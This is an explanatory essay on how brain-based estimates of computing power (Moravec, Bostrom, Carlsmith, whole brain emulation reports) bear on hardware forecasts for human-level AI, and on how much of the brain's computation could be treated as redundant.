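# Removing redundancy from brain designs, and what it does to hardware estimates for human-level AI

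## What does it mean to say that the brain wastes computation?

For decades, forecasters of artificial intelligence have used the human brain, a working example of general intelligence, to guess how much computing power a machine with human abilities would need. They usually count the brain's parts, work out how many arithmetic operations per second would imitate them, and ask when computers of that speed will exist. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argued that a cell-by-cell count gives too high an estimate. Evolution had to build with slow, noisy cells, but engineers who understood what a circuit of such cells accomplishes could perhaps get the same result with far fewer operations.

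The argument is a chain:

1. Imitating the brain cell by cell takes S operations per second.
2. A redesign that keeps only what matters for the abilities in question takes S/R, where R is the reduction factor.
3. Computers improve over time, so a machine of size S/R arrives before a machine of size S.

If the computing power that a given sum of money buys doubles every T years, the redesign brings the date forward by T × log₂ R years. A thousandfold reduction, the gap between Bostrom's high and low estimates, equals about ten doublings, which take ten years if the doubling time is one year and fifteen if it is eighteen months. An error of a factor of two in R shifts the date by only one doubling time.

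The second step introduces the idea of waste, which can mean several quite different things. Distinguishing them requires a few facts about the brain.

### Neurons, spikes and operations

The brain contains close to 100 billion neurons. A neuron has a cell body, a set of branches called dendrites on which it receives most of its inputs, and one long fibre, the axon, which carries its output. There is a voltage across the cell's outer membrane, and inputs push it up or down. When it crosses a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, runs down the axon. At its far end the axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, of which the human brain has roughly 100 trillion. A spike that reaches a synapse can trigger the release of a chemical, which crosses a tiny gap and shifts the voltage of the next cell. Neuroscientists call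 the expected size of that shift the synapse's weight. Weights change with experience, and those changes are a large part of learning. (Brains also use slower and more diffuse chemical signals, and cells other than neurons may play some part.)

Neurons are slow by the standards of electronics. Some can fire more than 100 times a second, but most fire far less often. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Synapses are also unreliable. More often than not, a spike arrives and the synapse releases no neurotransmitter.

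The usual unit of computer arithmetic is the FLOP, one operation such as an addition or a multiplication on two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Older texts use "ops" or "MIPS" (millions of instructions per second). These are not quite the same, but brain estimates are so rough that the difference hardly matters. The simplest way to translate brain activity into computer arithmetic is to add a synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage each time a spike arrives, which takes one FLOP. For scale, a V100, a graphics chip that sold for about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

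Estimates in FLOP/s assume that a machine has enough of everything else, including memory and the speed to move data, but either of these can be the limit. Carlsmith mentions Eugene Izhikevich, who could not store his brain simulation's 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights and had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step.

### Four kinds of redundancy

Redundancy here means computation in the brain that a designer could remove or merge without losing the ability in question. At least four things fit this definition.

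One form of waste is averaging. Since single cells are unreliable, the brain often has many of them carry the same signal. Bostrom points to large pools of neurons that fire in synchrony because the signal would otherwise be lost in the noise. The neuroscientist Markus Meister similarly told Carlsmith that the brain represents one variable with huge numbers of neurons, probably because a single neuron cannot do it robustly. Averaging N independent noisy signals reduces the noise only by a factor of √N, so a signal ten times cleaner takes a hundred times as many cells. Digital arithmetic has no such noise, so one number can replace the whole pool. But the designer has to know which cells belong together and that they really carry the same signal, since small differences between similar cells may be meaningful.

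A brain can't be restored from a backup, so an animal may benefit from having spare capacity in case of injury. Bostrom notes that when the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is damaged early in life, other areas often take over the functions that the lost region would have developed. A computer can be restored from a saved copy, which takes up storage but no operations per second, so a designer would leave the spare capacity out. This may save less computation than it seems to, however, because idle tissue hardly spikes and so adds almost nothing to an estimate of S based on counting spikes. Recovery also doesn't prove that any tissue was idle, since the area that takes over may have given up some of its own work. Bostrom cites these cases for a different reason, to argue that the cortex starts out flexible.

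Some of the brain's computation also serves functions that an AI does not need. A program that proves theorems, for example, does not need to smell or to control a gut. A designer can cut whole circuits of this kind by knowing what they are for, without knowing how they work. But the gain is limited, because dropping half of the brain's computation gives only R = 2, and reaching R = 1,000 this way would mean dropping 99.9 per cent of it. Carlsmith doubts that leaving out parts of the brain would save even a factor of ten. He also wants a computing budget that covers every cognitive task a human brain can perform, such as neurosurgery and calligraphy, and by that standard little of the brain is dispensable.

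Work-arounds for slow cells are harder to spot. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, so when an animal must act quickly, its nervous system has time for only a limited number of sequential steps and must do much of the work in parallel. To find one entry in a sorted list of a million under the same time pressure, slow parts would compare all million entries at once. A chip that takes a billion steps a second can halve the list repeatedly and finish after about twenty comparisons, a fifty-thousandth of the work. The example is artificial, and nobody has shown that brain circuits hide savings on that scale. The saving has to come from a different method, because speed alone doesn't reduce the number of operations. A chip that runs one routine over a million patches of an image, one after another, needs fewer parts than a million parallel circuits but does just as much arithmetic.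 Finding a more efficient method requires understanding what the circuit computes, and neuroscientists mostly lack that understanding outside the sensory and motor periphery.

These savings overlap, so we can't estimate each one separately and multiply them. A pool of a hundred cells that averages out noise will also survive the death of five of them. A designer who replaces the pool with a single number has already removed the spare cells, so subtracting them again would be double counting.

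R can also be large without any waste, if S was estimated by counting at the wrong level. Carlsmith tries the cell-by-cell method on the V100. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second, so counting one operation per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can do. The estimate is too high because a single multiplication takes a great many transistors working together, not because the chip has duplicates or spares. If the brain similarly needs many neurons working together for each step of what it computes, a redesign could save an enormous factor even if the brain has no slack. Whether it does is unknown, and counting at the wrong level can also give an estimate that is too low.

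### Enough, the minimum, and the cost of learning

Carlsmith compares making brain-based estimates to planning a bridge when only one bridge exists. Counting its bricks might show that 100,000 are enough, but not how few a better design could use. S is likewise a budget that would suffice given the right software, and so is S/R if the redesign works.

Moravec's (1998) figure for the brain is closer to a claim about how much computation would be enough than about the minimum needed, though it sounds like a minimum, as some other older estimates do. A chart in *Power and Presence* rates animals and machines by the "smallest general-purpose computer needed to mimic their behavior". But he calculated the brain's figure by scaling up the robot-vision programs of his day, and better programs could lower it.

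The true minimum could be far below the brain's budget for most tasks and still close to it for a few. Paul Christiano, who advised on the investigation, expected that for at least some tasks, the brain uses most of its resources and its methods are nearly as efficient as possible, though Carlsmith did not examine the claim. If Christiano is right, R is not far above 1 for a machine that must match humans at everything, because the task that needs the most computation determines the machine's size. A machine that only has to do most kinds of office work or scientific research might need much less computation, so the value of R depends on which abilities are required.

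Both S and S/R measure running compute, the operations per second that a finished system needs. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce that system by learning, and it can be vastly larger than the compute needed for a single use. ResNet-152, an image classifier, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a ratio of a billion, according to figures that Carlsmith cites. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played about five million games against itself during training. As early as 1998, Moravec pictured big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, which would do the learning once and copy the results into many modest machines.

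This is a serious gap in the chain. Training consists largely of running the system over and over, so a smaller system takes less computation to train, other things being equal. But a compact design might need more practice to reach the same skill, or might be one that no known training process would find. Ordinary data centres might therefore have the hardware to run a human-level system years before anyone could afford to produce one.

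### Why evolution might leave waste, and why it might not

Natural selection modifies what already exists. It can't scrap a poor component and start again, as an engineer can, because every generation along the way has to survive. Carlsmith quotes a 1988 remark by Moravec about how neurons pass messages by releasing chemicals that act on the membranes of other cells. Even the simplest free-swimming bacteria have something like this mechanism, and animals seem to be stuck with it.

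A brain also has to fit inside a skull, grow by itself, and develop from a small set of instructions. Moravec puts the human genome at a few billion bits, while the brain has 100 billion neurons with many connections each. The genome therefore cannot specify each connection separately, and he describes the brain as largely made up of regular structures that learning then trims. Designers with ample storage don't have this limit. Selection also favoured survival and reproduction, not scientific ability as such. Bostrom observes that whales and dolphins have much bigger cortices than humans but lack human-level abstract understanding, so a large amount of cortex can evidently serve other purposes.

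One argument against all this is that brain tissue uses so much energy that the supply limits how often neurons can fire. Carlsmith would find it very surprising, on evolutionary grounds, if large parts of the brain that use a lot of energy were strictly unnecessary. That seems right as an argument against idle tissue. It has less force against averaging and work-arounds, because selection saves energy and materials, while the chain is about arithmetic operations. A brain could use energy efficiently and still do many things that a chip could skip. Unreliable synapses may be an example. A more reliable synapse needs more sites for releasing its chemical, and Carlsmith guesses that the resources this takes have a lot to do with why the brain tolerates so much noise.

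Old brain mechanisms can also acquire new uses. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that evolution adds complexity rather than simplifying. Carlsmith lists this as one reason simple models of the brain may leave out too much, since animals may have come to depend on the additions, though it could also be a reason to expect unnecessary parts.

General reasoning about evolution therefore does not fix R, even roughly. Before the chain yields a date, someone has to answer more specific questions:

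- How large is S, and at what level of detail should one count?
- How much of that computation is duplicated, idle or irrelevant to the abilities that matter, and how much does it only look that way?
- Which properties of a neuron must a substitute keep?
- How much training would the compact system need, and how fast is affordable computing power growing by then?
- Can anyone find the compact design early enough? Bostrom raises this problem about his own estimate. He expects efficient modules to replace groups of a thousand neurons, but if engineers can build such modules only after building a whole brain, the saving arrives after human-level AI and does nothing to bring it forward.

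## How much computing power would a direct copy of the brain need?

Carlsmith has a name for estimating S by counting the brain's parts: the mechanistic method. Bostrom's high estimate from 1997 is about as simple as such a calculation gets:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses per neuron × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

His result is 10¹⁷ operations per second. The last factor counts one operation for every bit a signal carries, which is a convention, not a measurement.

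Bostrom thought the true figure could not be much higher than this but might be much lower. He considered raising it because whether a neuron fires can depend on the exact timing of its inputs. He thought a simulation would need time steps of about a millisecond to capture that. His figure corresponds to steps of ten milliseconds, so the finer steps would multiply it by ten. He kept the original figure because the other numbers he used seemed, if anything, too high; one was too high by a factor of at least thirty.

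### Correcting the firing rate

Some neurons fire 100 times a second, but the brain could not supply enough energy for all of them to do so. In *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016), the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg estimates that the brain would exceed its normal energy use if its neurons averaged more than about 3 spikes per second, and he thinks even this limit is probably too high. He also quotes a rougher calculation by Karlheinz Meier, in which 100 billion neurons firing once a second use 10 watts for spikes and their 10¹⁵ synapses use another 10. At 100 spikes per second, the same calculation gives 2,000 watts, compared with the roughly 20 watts the brain actually uses.

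Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second is 100 to 1,000 times lower than Bostrom's. Putting it into Bostrom's formula and changing nothing else gives 2.5 × 10¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. (Busy neurons don't upset this, because the formula adds up spikes over the whole brain and only the average matters.)

Correcting the firing rate removes no redundancy, because the copy still contains every neuron and synapse and processes every spike. Yet the correction is about as large as the whole saving that Bostrom attributed to redundancy. His low estimate, 10¹⁴, is scaled up from Moravec's robot-vision programs and doesn't depend on a firing rate, so only the high estimate falls. This narrows the gap between the two from a factor of 1,000 (2,500 before rounding) to somewhere between 2.5 and 25.

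So a forecaster who corrects the firing rate can't keep dividing by 1,000. Doing so would give a brain-equivalent of around 10¹² operations per second, and the comparison that originally supported the thousandfold saving would no longer support it. A large R might still be right, but it would need a different argument.

### What happens at a synapse

Carlsmith's version of the calculation uses ranges instead of single values:

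| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike through a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Product, in FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The top of the range is close to Bostrom's old figure, but only by coincidence. Carlsmith assumes twice as many synapses, a hundredth of the firing rate, and twenty times as many operations per signal.

The last input, FLOP per spike, accounts for two of the four factors of ten in the spread. One FLOP covers the simplest treatment, a single addition per spike, but real synapses are more complicated. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes the models that neuroscientists use to capture this. In some, the response to a spike rises and fades over time instead of arriving all at once. In others, each spike uses up part of the synapse's pool of resources, so successive spikes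 in a rapid burst have less and less effect. These refinements take more arithmetic per spike, and the upper value of 100 allows for them.

Simulating the neurons themselves also takes computation, and a low firing rate may not reduce it. A simulation that advances in fixed time steps has to update a cell's voltage at every step, whether or not the cell fires. Sandberg cites Izhikevich's figures for simulating one neuron for one millisecond: 13 FLOP for a simple model that reproduces the timing of spikes, and about 1,200 for the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the membrane. For 10¹¹ neurons, this gives 1.3 × 10¹⁵ and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Both totals are far above 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range. That figure can only be right if a cell model that needs even less computation, or a longer time step, is good enough.

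AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reaches a similar estimate by a different method. It starts with an estimate that the brain performs between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ "traversed edges" per second, a measure of how fast a computer can follow links in a network. A handful of supercomputers perform roughly 500 FLOP for each link they follow. If the brain had the same ratio, it would be equivalent to about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But AI Impacts did not investigate whether brains resemble supercomputers in this respect, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

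### How far down does the copy have to go?

All of these calculations assume that neurons and synapses are the right parts to count. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) considered what would happen if they were not. Whole brain emulation is more demanding than human-level AI because it requires scanning a particular brain and running a software model faithful enough to behave like the original. They set out eleven levels of detail for such a model, from high-level modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the invited experts thought the necessary detail lay in levels 4 to 6. The table gives those levels and the one above them.

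| Level | What the model tracks | Items to update | FLOP per item | Updates per second | Published total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Spikes of single neurons, changing state of each synapse | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels within each cell | 10¹⁵ compartments | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10²² |
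| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10²⁵ |

(The inputs for level 4 actually multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸. Later writers, AI Impacts among them, repeat the published number.)

Bostrom's 1997 estimate and Carlsmith's synapse count are both at level 4. Level 5 divides each neuron into about 10,000 small compartments and calculates the electrical state of each, so a signal can change as it travels along a branch. Level 6 adds chemistry, with ten times as many compartments and about a hundred substances tracked in each, so the number of items grows a thousandfold. The next levels cover proteins and then protein complexes, and a model of every molecule would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

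A copy of the brain can leave out the details below some level only if they don't affect what happens above it, a condition that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Physicists can predict a laser beam without following every atom, but a simulation of a turbulent fluid that leaves out the small eddies gets the large ones wrong. Nobody has established whether the brain has such a cut-off, or where it would be. Two people at the workshop thought that models cruder than level 4 might be enough, while two others thought that the first emulations might have to go down to level 8 or 9.

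Level 3 is particularly relevant to the redundancy argument because it groups the brain's 10¹¹ neurons into 10⁸ populations of a thousand each, the same size of block that Bostrom hoped to replace with an efficient module. Going by the inputs in the table, moving from level 4 to level 3 cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 10,000, with a hundredth as many connections, a tenth of the arithmetic on each, and a tenth as many updates. Sandberg and Bostrom mention that groups of neurons might be what matters, rather than single cells, but they rate this as "perhaps less likely" than a cut-off at the synapse or at the level of chemical concentrations.

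These figures are probably somewhat high for an AI forecast, because an emulation has to preserve one particular person's memories and skills, and a machine that can do a person's work doesn't. John Fiala, a workshop participant, wanted at least level 4 to preserve that individuality. But he also thought that level 6 or lower was probably necessary to capture how ion channels, chemical messengers inside the cell and random synaptic release contribute to the brain's computation, and that concern applies to AI as well.

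Sandberg and Bostrom also expect early emulations to need more detail than later ones, because researchers won't yet know what they can safely leave out. If so, S itself falls as neuroscience advances, and the first working copy might need more computing power than any later one.

### The Blue Brain extrapolation

In 2005 the Blue Brain project, a collaboration between a Swiss institute and IBM, set out to simulate a column of neocortex with 10,000 realistically shaped neurons, active ion channels and 10 to 100 million synapses, in real time, on a computer capable of 22.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s. In a postscript to his paper that October, Bostrom scaled this up to a whole brain and got about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, a hundred times his own high estimate. He wrote that if the project succeeded, it would provide hard evidence of an upper bound on the computing power needed.

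The extrapolation is rougher than it looks. It corresponds to about a million columns, and hence 10 billion neurons, a tenth of the number he used in 1997. With all 100 billion, the answer would be 2 × 10²⁰. The extrapolation is also based on the computer's capacity rather than a count of what the simulation needed. Both figures are well below the 10²² that Sandberg and Bostrom later gave for the same general kind of model, so estimates for a detailed copy can differ by a factor of 50 or 500 even for the same level of detail.

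Bostrom never got the evidence he hoped for. Maximilian Schons reports in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that Blue Brain published partial models of the rat brain, including one with 4.2 million neurons, and that several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

### Hardware estimates from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues revisited the question seventeen years after Sandberg and Bostrom and still described hardware requirements as radically uncertain, because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. They worked through two scenarios as reference points.

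The less demanding scenario uses "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, each modeled as a single voltage that drifts back to its resting value between inputs and resets after each spike. The other scenario divides each neuron into five connected compartments, each with Hodgkin–Huxley ion channels, and lets synapses temporarily weaken with use. In both, the computer updates every neuron and synapse at each time step, typically 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second.

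In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, an online summary of the report, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give round totals:

| Brain | Computing power | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse (70 million neurons) | 5–10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1–2 terabytes |
| Human (86 billion neurons) | about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 1–3 petabytes |

The human figure of 10¹⁹ operations a second is 10,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. Most of the gap comes from how often synapses are updated, not from a disagreement about the brain. Carlsmith counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens at most about once a second on average. A program with fixed time steps updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, although nearly always nothing has happened since the last update. Dividing 10¹⁹ by 10,000 updates a second leaves 10¹⁵ operations per update, or about ten for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, which is well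 within Carlsmith's range.

Programmers can avoid much of this with event-driven simulation, which updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. At ten operations per spike and one spike per second, 10¹⁴ synapses would need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the method to save a few orders of magnitude, but they note that most current software doesn't support it and that tracking events adds overhead in dense, busy networks. Event-driven simulation also doesn't suit Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, whose voltages change continuously. At 1,200 FLOP per millisecond for each compartment, five-compartment neurons would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a human brain, even if the synapses needed no computation.

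As with the firing rate, this kind of saving removes waste from the simulation, but it is easy to mistake for redundancy in the brain. If someone takes 10¹⁹ as S and then finds a design that runs on 10¹⁵, R is 10,000, but that whole factor may only reflect the fact that most synapses are quiet most of the time.

Neither scenario includes the slower chemical signals that adjust whole circuits, the brain's non-neuronal cells, or long-term changes in synapses, so neither emulation could form new memories. Zanichelli and colleagues say that even the five-compartment version is not an upper bound, since highly detailed models might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. The group's estimates also differ. In his guide, Schons estimates that a digital neuron with its synapses needs 1 to 10 million operations per second. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to roughly 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸, a tenth or a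 hundredth of the total in the report he helped write.

In practice, moving data may limit a simulation more than arithmetic does. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that, even with the simplest neurons, a mouse brain would take about 20 GPUs (the graphics chips that also run most AI) and a human brain about 20,000, and that the chips would spend most of their time moving data. The nearest thing to a test is a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China, with 86 billion model neurons on 14,000 GPUs. It ran at 1/120 of real-time speed, limited by the connections between chips. It also had only about 600 synapses per neuron, five to ten times too few, and its wiring diagram was extrapolated from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells. It therefore provides some evidence about hardware but very little about whether a model at that level of detail would think.

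In 1997 Bostrom judged that speed would be a tighter constraint than memory, because the ratio between them had stayed more or less constant throughout the history of computing. Speed has since grown much faster than memory. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with the recent American supercomputer El Capitan, which is about 42,400 times faster but has only 540 times as much memory. Assuming a lower firing rate also makes memory a tighter constraint relative to speed, because it reduces the arithmetic but not the number of stored synapses. With Bostrom's synapse count and one byte per synapse, a copy of the brain needs 5 × 10¹⁴ bytes however often its neurons fire.

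### Carlsmith's conclusion

Carlsmith thinks it "more likely than not" that a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could match the brain's performance if it had suitable software. That is the middle of his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ on a logarithmic scale. He finds the range plausible partly because of the direct arguments for it and partly because some of the experts he consulted were sympathetic to it, although others were more sceptical. He finds the reasons to expect a lower number stronger than the reasons to expect a higher one. He takes estimates based on programs that do part of the visual cortex's work as weak evidence that the range is not much too low.

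The claim allows any method, so it would still hold if a faithful copy needed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s but a cleverer design could do the same work with a tenth of that. Dividing the figure by R could therefore count part of the same reduction twice. A safer value for S is a narrower estimate in his appendix, which covers the computing power needed to run one specific type of brain model. His median for that is also around 10¹⁵.

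Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, so the chance that it falls short could be anything up to a half. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at under 10 per cent, partly because of a physical argument about the energy needed to erase information. He is a philosopher by training, describes his numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations, and warns that his way of finding experts may have favoured people inclined to low estimates. AI Impacts found published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸, some of which it did not consider credible even at first sight.

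The spread in these estimates affects the date of human-level hardware at least as much as redundancy does. A thousandfold reduction from removing redundancy equals ten doublings of computing power, while the range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ spans thirteen doublings, and from 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ about twenty.

Researchers still use this kind of estimate for other purposes, such as predicting the number of future digital minds. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, cites a 2025 work by Carlsmith and an older one by Bostrom that attempt this using the number of basic operations computers perform. Shiller mainly counts individual AI systems instead, and points out that a total number of operations is useful only to someone who already has a sense of what it means.

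## How does a program that replaces a known circuit lower the estimate?

Estimating the brain's computation by counting neurons and synapses doesn't require knowing what they accomplish. Another way is to pick a part of the brain whose job engineers can already program, see how much computing the program needs, and scale up to the whole brain. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. Moravec used it to get his figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second, which Bostrom adopted as his low estimate.

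### Moravec's retina calculation

The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals through several kinds of intermediate cell to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Moravec took each axon to report on one small patch of the image, signalling either a difference in brightness across the patch (an edge) or a change over time (a motion). Robot-vision programs did similar things to video images and needed about 100 instructions for each edge or motion. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, so:

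1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

This is 1,000 instructions per second for each of 100 billion neurons, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind very efficient programs that imitate what a group of about a thousand neurons does as a whole. Such a program would have a million instructions per second for the entire group, which is as much as Bostrom's high estimate allows for a single neuron.

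Bostrom attributed the gap between 10¹⁴ and his own 10¹⁷ to redundancy, which engineers could remove by replacing whole modules of a thousand neurons. He admitted that nobody yet knew enough about the neocortex to do this, but he expected researchers to learn enough at about the same time as they became able to assemble simulated neurons into a working brain. Further optimisation might lower the figure, but he doubted that the first human-level systems would need less than about 10¹⁴. He also guessed that replacing modules would cut the memory requirement by at least a factor of ten, compared with a factor of a thousand for speed, which would make the memory and speed requirements about equally hard to meet.

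Deep Blue's near-even match with Garry Kasparov adds very little support for the estimate. Moravec (1998) pointed out in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that the chips in IBM's Deep Blue processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would, which is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. The match result is what one would expect if Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. One third or one three-thousandth would have sounded about as plausible, and those would put the brain at 10¹³ or 10¹⁶ instructions per second.

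The estimate depends heavily on the choice of task. Carlsmith points out that multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head uses a great many spikes, while a computer does it with one FLOP. Moravec rated humans at under a millionth of a MIPS for general-purpose calculation, or less than one instruction per second. Even if arithmetic occupied only a millionth of the brain, scaling up from it would give the whole brain less than 1 MIPS, while Moravec rated a housefly at 100 MIPS. The method only makes sense for tasks that the brain does well. Vision is a better candidate than arithmetic or chess because natural selection strongly favored animals that were good at spotting food and predators.

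### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's multiplier of 100,000 is uncertain, partly because sources disagree about the size of the retina. In a later version, he compared the brain's weight with that of the retina's processing circuitry, which he put at 0.02 grams. Carlsmith cites figures from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar that imply 0.4 grams, twenty times as much. That makes the brain only about 4,000 times as heavy and lowers the estimate to 4 × 10¹².

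In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), Anders Sandberg raised a more basic objection, that volumes can't be compared when the tissues have different structures. He counted neurons instead. The retina has about 10⁸ and the brain, by his figures, 10¹¹ to 10¹², so the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's estimate might be too small by a factor of ten or a hundred, but by his own numbers it is too large by that much. With the usual count of 10¹¹ neurons, the whole-brain estimate is 10¹².

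Moravec defended his use of volume by arguing that evolution can choose two small neurons as easily as one twice as large, since both need the same materials and energy. He therefore expected evolution to maximise useful computation per unit of volume, not per cell. One neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of fifty neurons with fifty synapses each. This is a fair objection to counting cells, and it matters for the retina, whose neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. But it also supports counting synapses, which gives a higher figure than Moravec's.

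Carlsmith lists these options and one based on energy use. The last column of the table divides Bostrom's 10¹⁷ by each result.

| Scaled by | Brain relative to retina | Whole-brain estimate (operations per second) | Gap below 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000–10,000 | 10¹²–10¹³ | 10,000–100,000 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10¹² | 25,000 |
| Mass or volume | 4,000–100,000 | 4 × 10¹²–10¹⁴ | 1,000–25,000 |
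| Synapses | 100,000–1,000,000 | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ | 100–1,000 |

Bostrom reads the last column as the brain's redundancy. Its values range from 100 to 100,000, although every row describes the same brain and the same robot-vision program. Correcting the firing rate in his high estimate would shrink every entry by a further factor of 100 to 1,000, leaving the smallest at 1 or less. The well-known factor of 1,000 is a ratio of two rough estimates made by different methods from different data, not a measurement of redundancy.

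Treating groups of neurons as units doesn't guarantee a low figure either. In his 1998 comments, Sandberg made a second estimate from cortical columns. He assumed that each column contains about 100 neurons and represents a single state, which gives around 10⁸ columns. If each connects to 1 per cent of the others, there are 10¹⁴ links. At 100 spikes per second and one instruction per spike, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, even though the estimate leaves out individual neurons. Most of the computation comes from the connections between groups, so merging the cells inside a group saves little unless the links between groups also become fewer or carry fewer spikes.

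### Does the program do what the retina does?

Moravec's program detects edges and motion, but neuroscientists have since found that the retina does much more. According to Carlsmith, its output partly makes up for the delay in registering a moving object, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to different levels of light, and helps to suppress vision while the eyes jump. Ten images a second may also be too few, since Moravec acknowledged in 1988 that people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second.

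These omissions might raise the estimate by a modest factor, but some newer models of the retina suggest a very large one. The models are artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units, which researchers train to predict how ganglion cells will fire when the retina views natural scenes. Carlsmith works through two of them:

- Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network on ganglion cells from salamanders. Its predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the recorded responses, and 0.8 is about as well as the retina's own responses agree with one another. Carlsmith's figure for the computation is about 10⁷ FLOP/s per ganglion cell.
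- Batty and colleagues (2017) used primate cells and a network with two layers that also feeds its earlier states back in. It captured around 80 per cent of the variation that a model could hope to explain, at about 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell.

Moravec budgets 1,000 instructions per second per cell. For a million cells, the networks would need 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 10,000 and 100,000 times his figure. Scaling up to the brain by the routes in the table gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At the top of that range, replacing circuits with programs would take a thousand times more computing power than Bostrom's neuron-by-neuron count.

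Carlsmith takes this only as weak evidence for a higher requirement, with good reason. Most of the computation in these networks happens in the first layer, which many ganglion cells can share, so the computation per cell depends on how many cells share it. The salamander network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict a single cell. Carlsmith's figure of 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell assumes that 2,500 cells share the network, and he is unsure how to pick the right number. No one had shown, either, that the networks need to be this big. An efficient image classifier running ten times a second would use about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, half as much as the salamander network, to recognise what is in images with about 60 times as many input values.

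On the other hand, the networks take in only small black-and-white images, don't adapt to changing light, and were trained on a narrow range of scenes. The neuroscientist E.J. Chichilnisky told Carlsmith that when a model of the retina is slightly inaccurate, nobody knows whether the inaccuracy matters.

Moravec wanted a program that would do the retina's job for a robot, whereas the network builders wanted to predict spikes. If the rest of the visual system uses only the edges and motions, most of the detail in the spikes is unnecessary and his figure is the relevant one. If it also uses fine differences in timing, his program is not really a substitute. We can't tell which is true from the retina's behaviour alone, because that depends on what the brain does with the signals.

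### A like-for-like comparison

Bostrom's ratio compares a count of the whole brain's parts with a program for one small piece of it. It would be better to apply both methods to the same tissue. Sarpeshkar's figures let us do this roughly for the retina, though Carlsmith, who reports them, doesn't have much confidence in them. Sarpeshkar estimates that the retina has about a billion synapses and that each needs at least one multiplication, twelve times a second, which comes to 1.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Moravec's program needs 10⁹, so R is about 12 for the retina.

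With Bostrom's assumptions of 100 signals per second and five operations per signal, the same billion synapses need 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second, and R is 500. With the salamander network as the substitute and Sarpeshkar's count as the direct copy, R is about one eight-hundredth, so the "efficient" replacement needs far more computation than the cells it replaces. (The rate of signalling is itself a slightly artificial notion here, since some neurons in early sensory systems release their chemical continuously instead of in response to spikes.)

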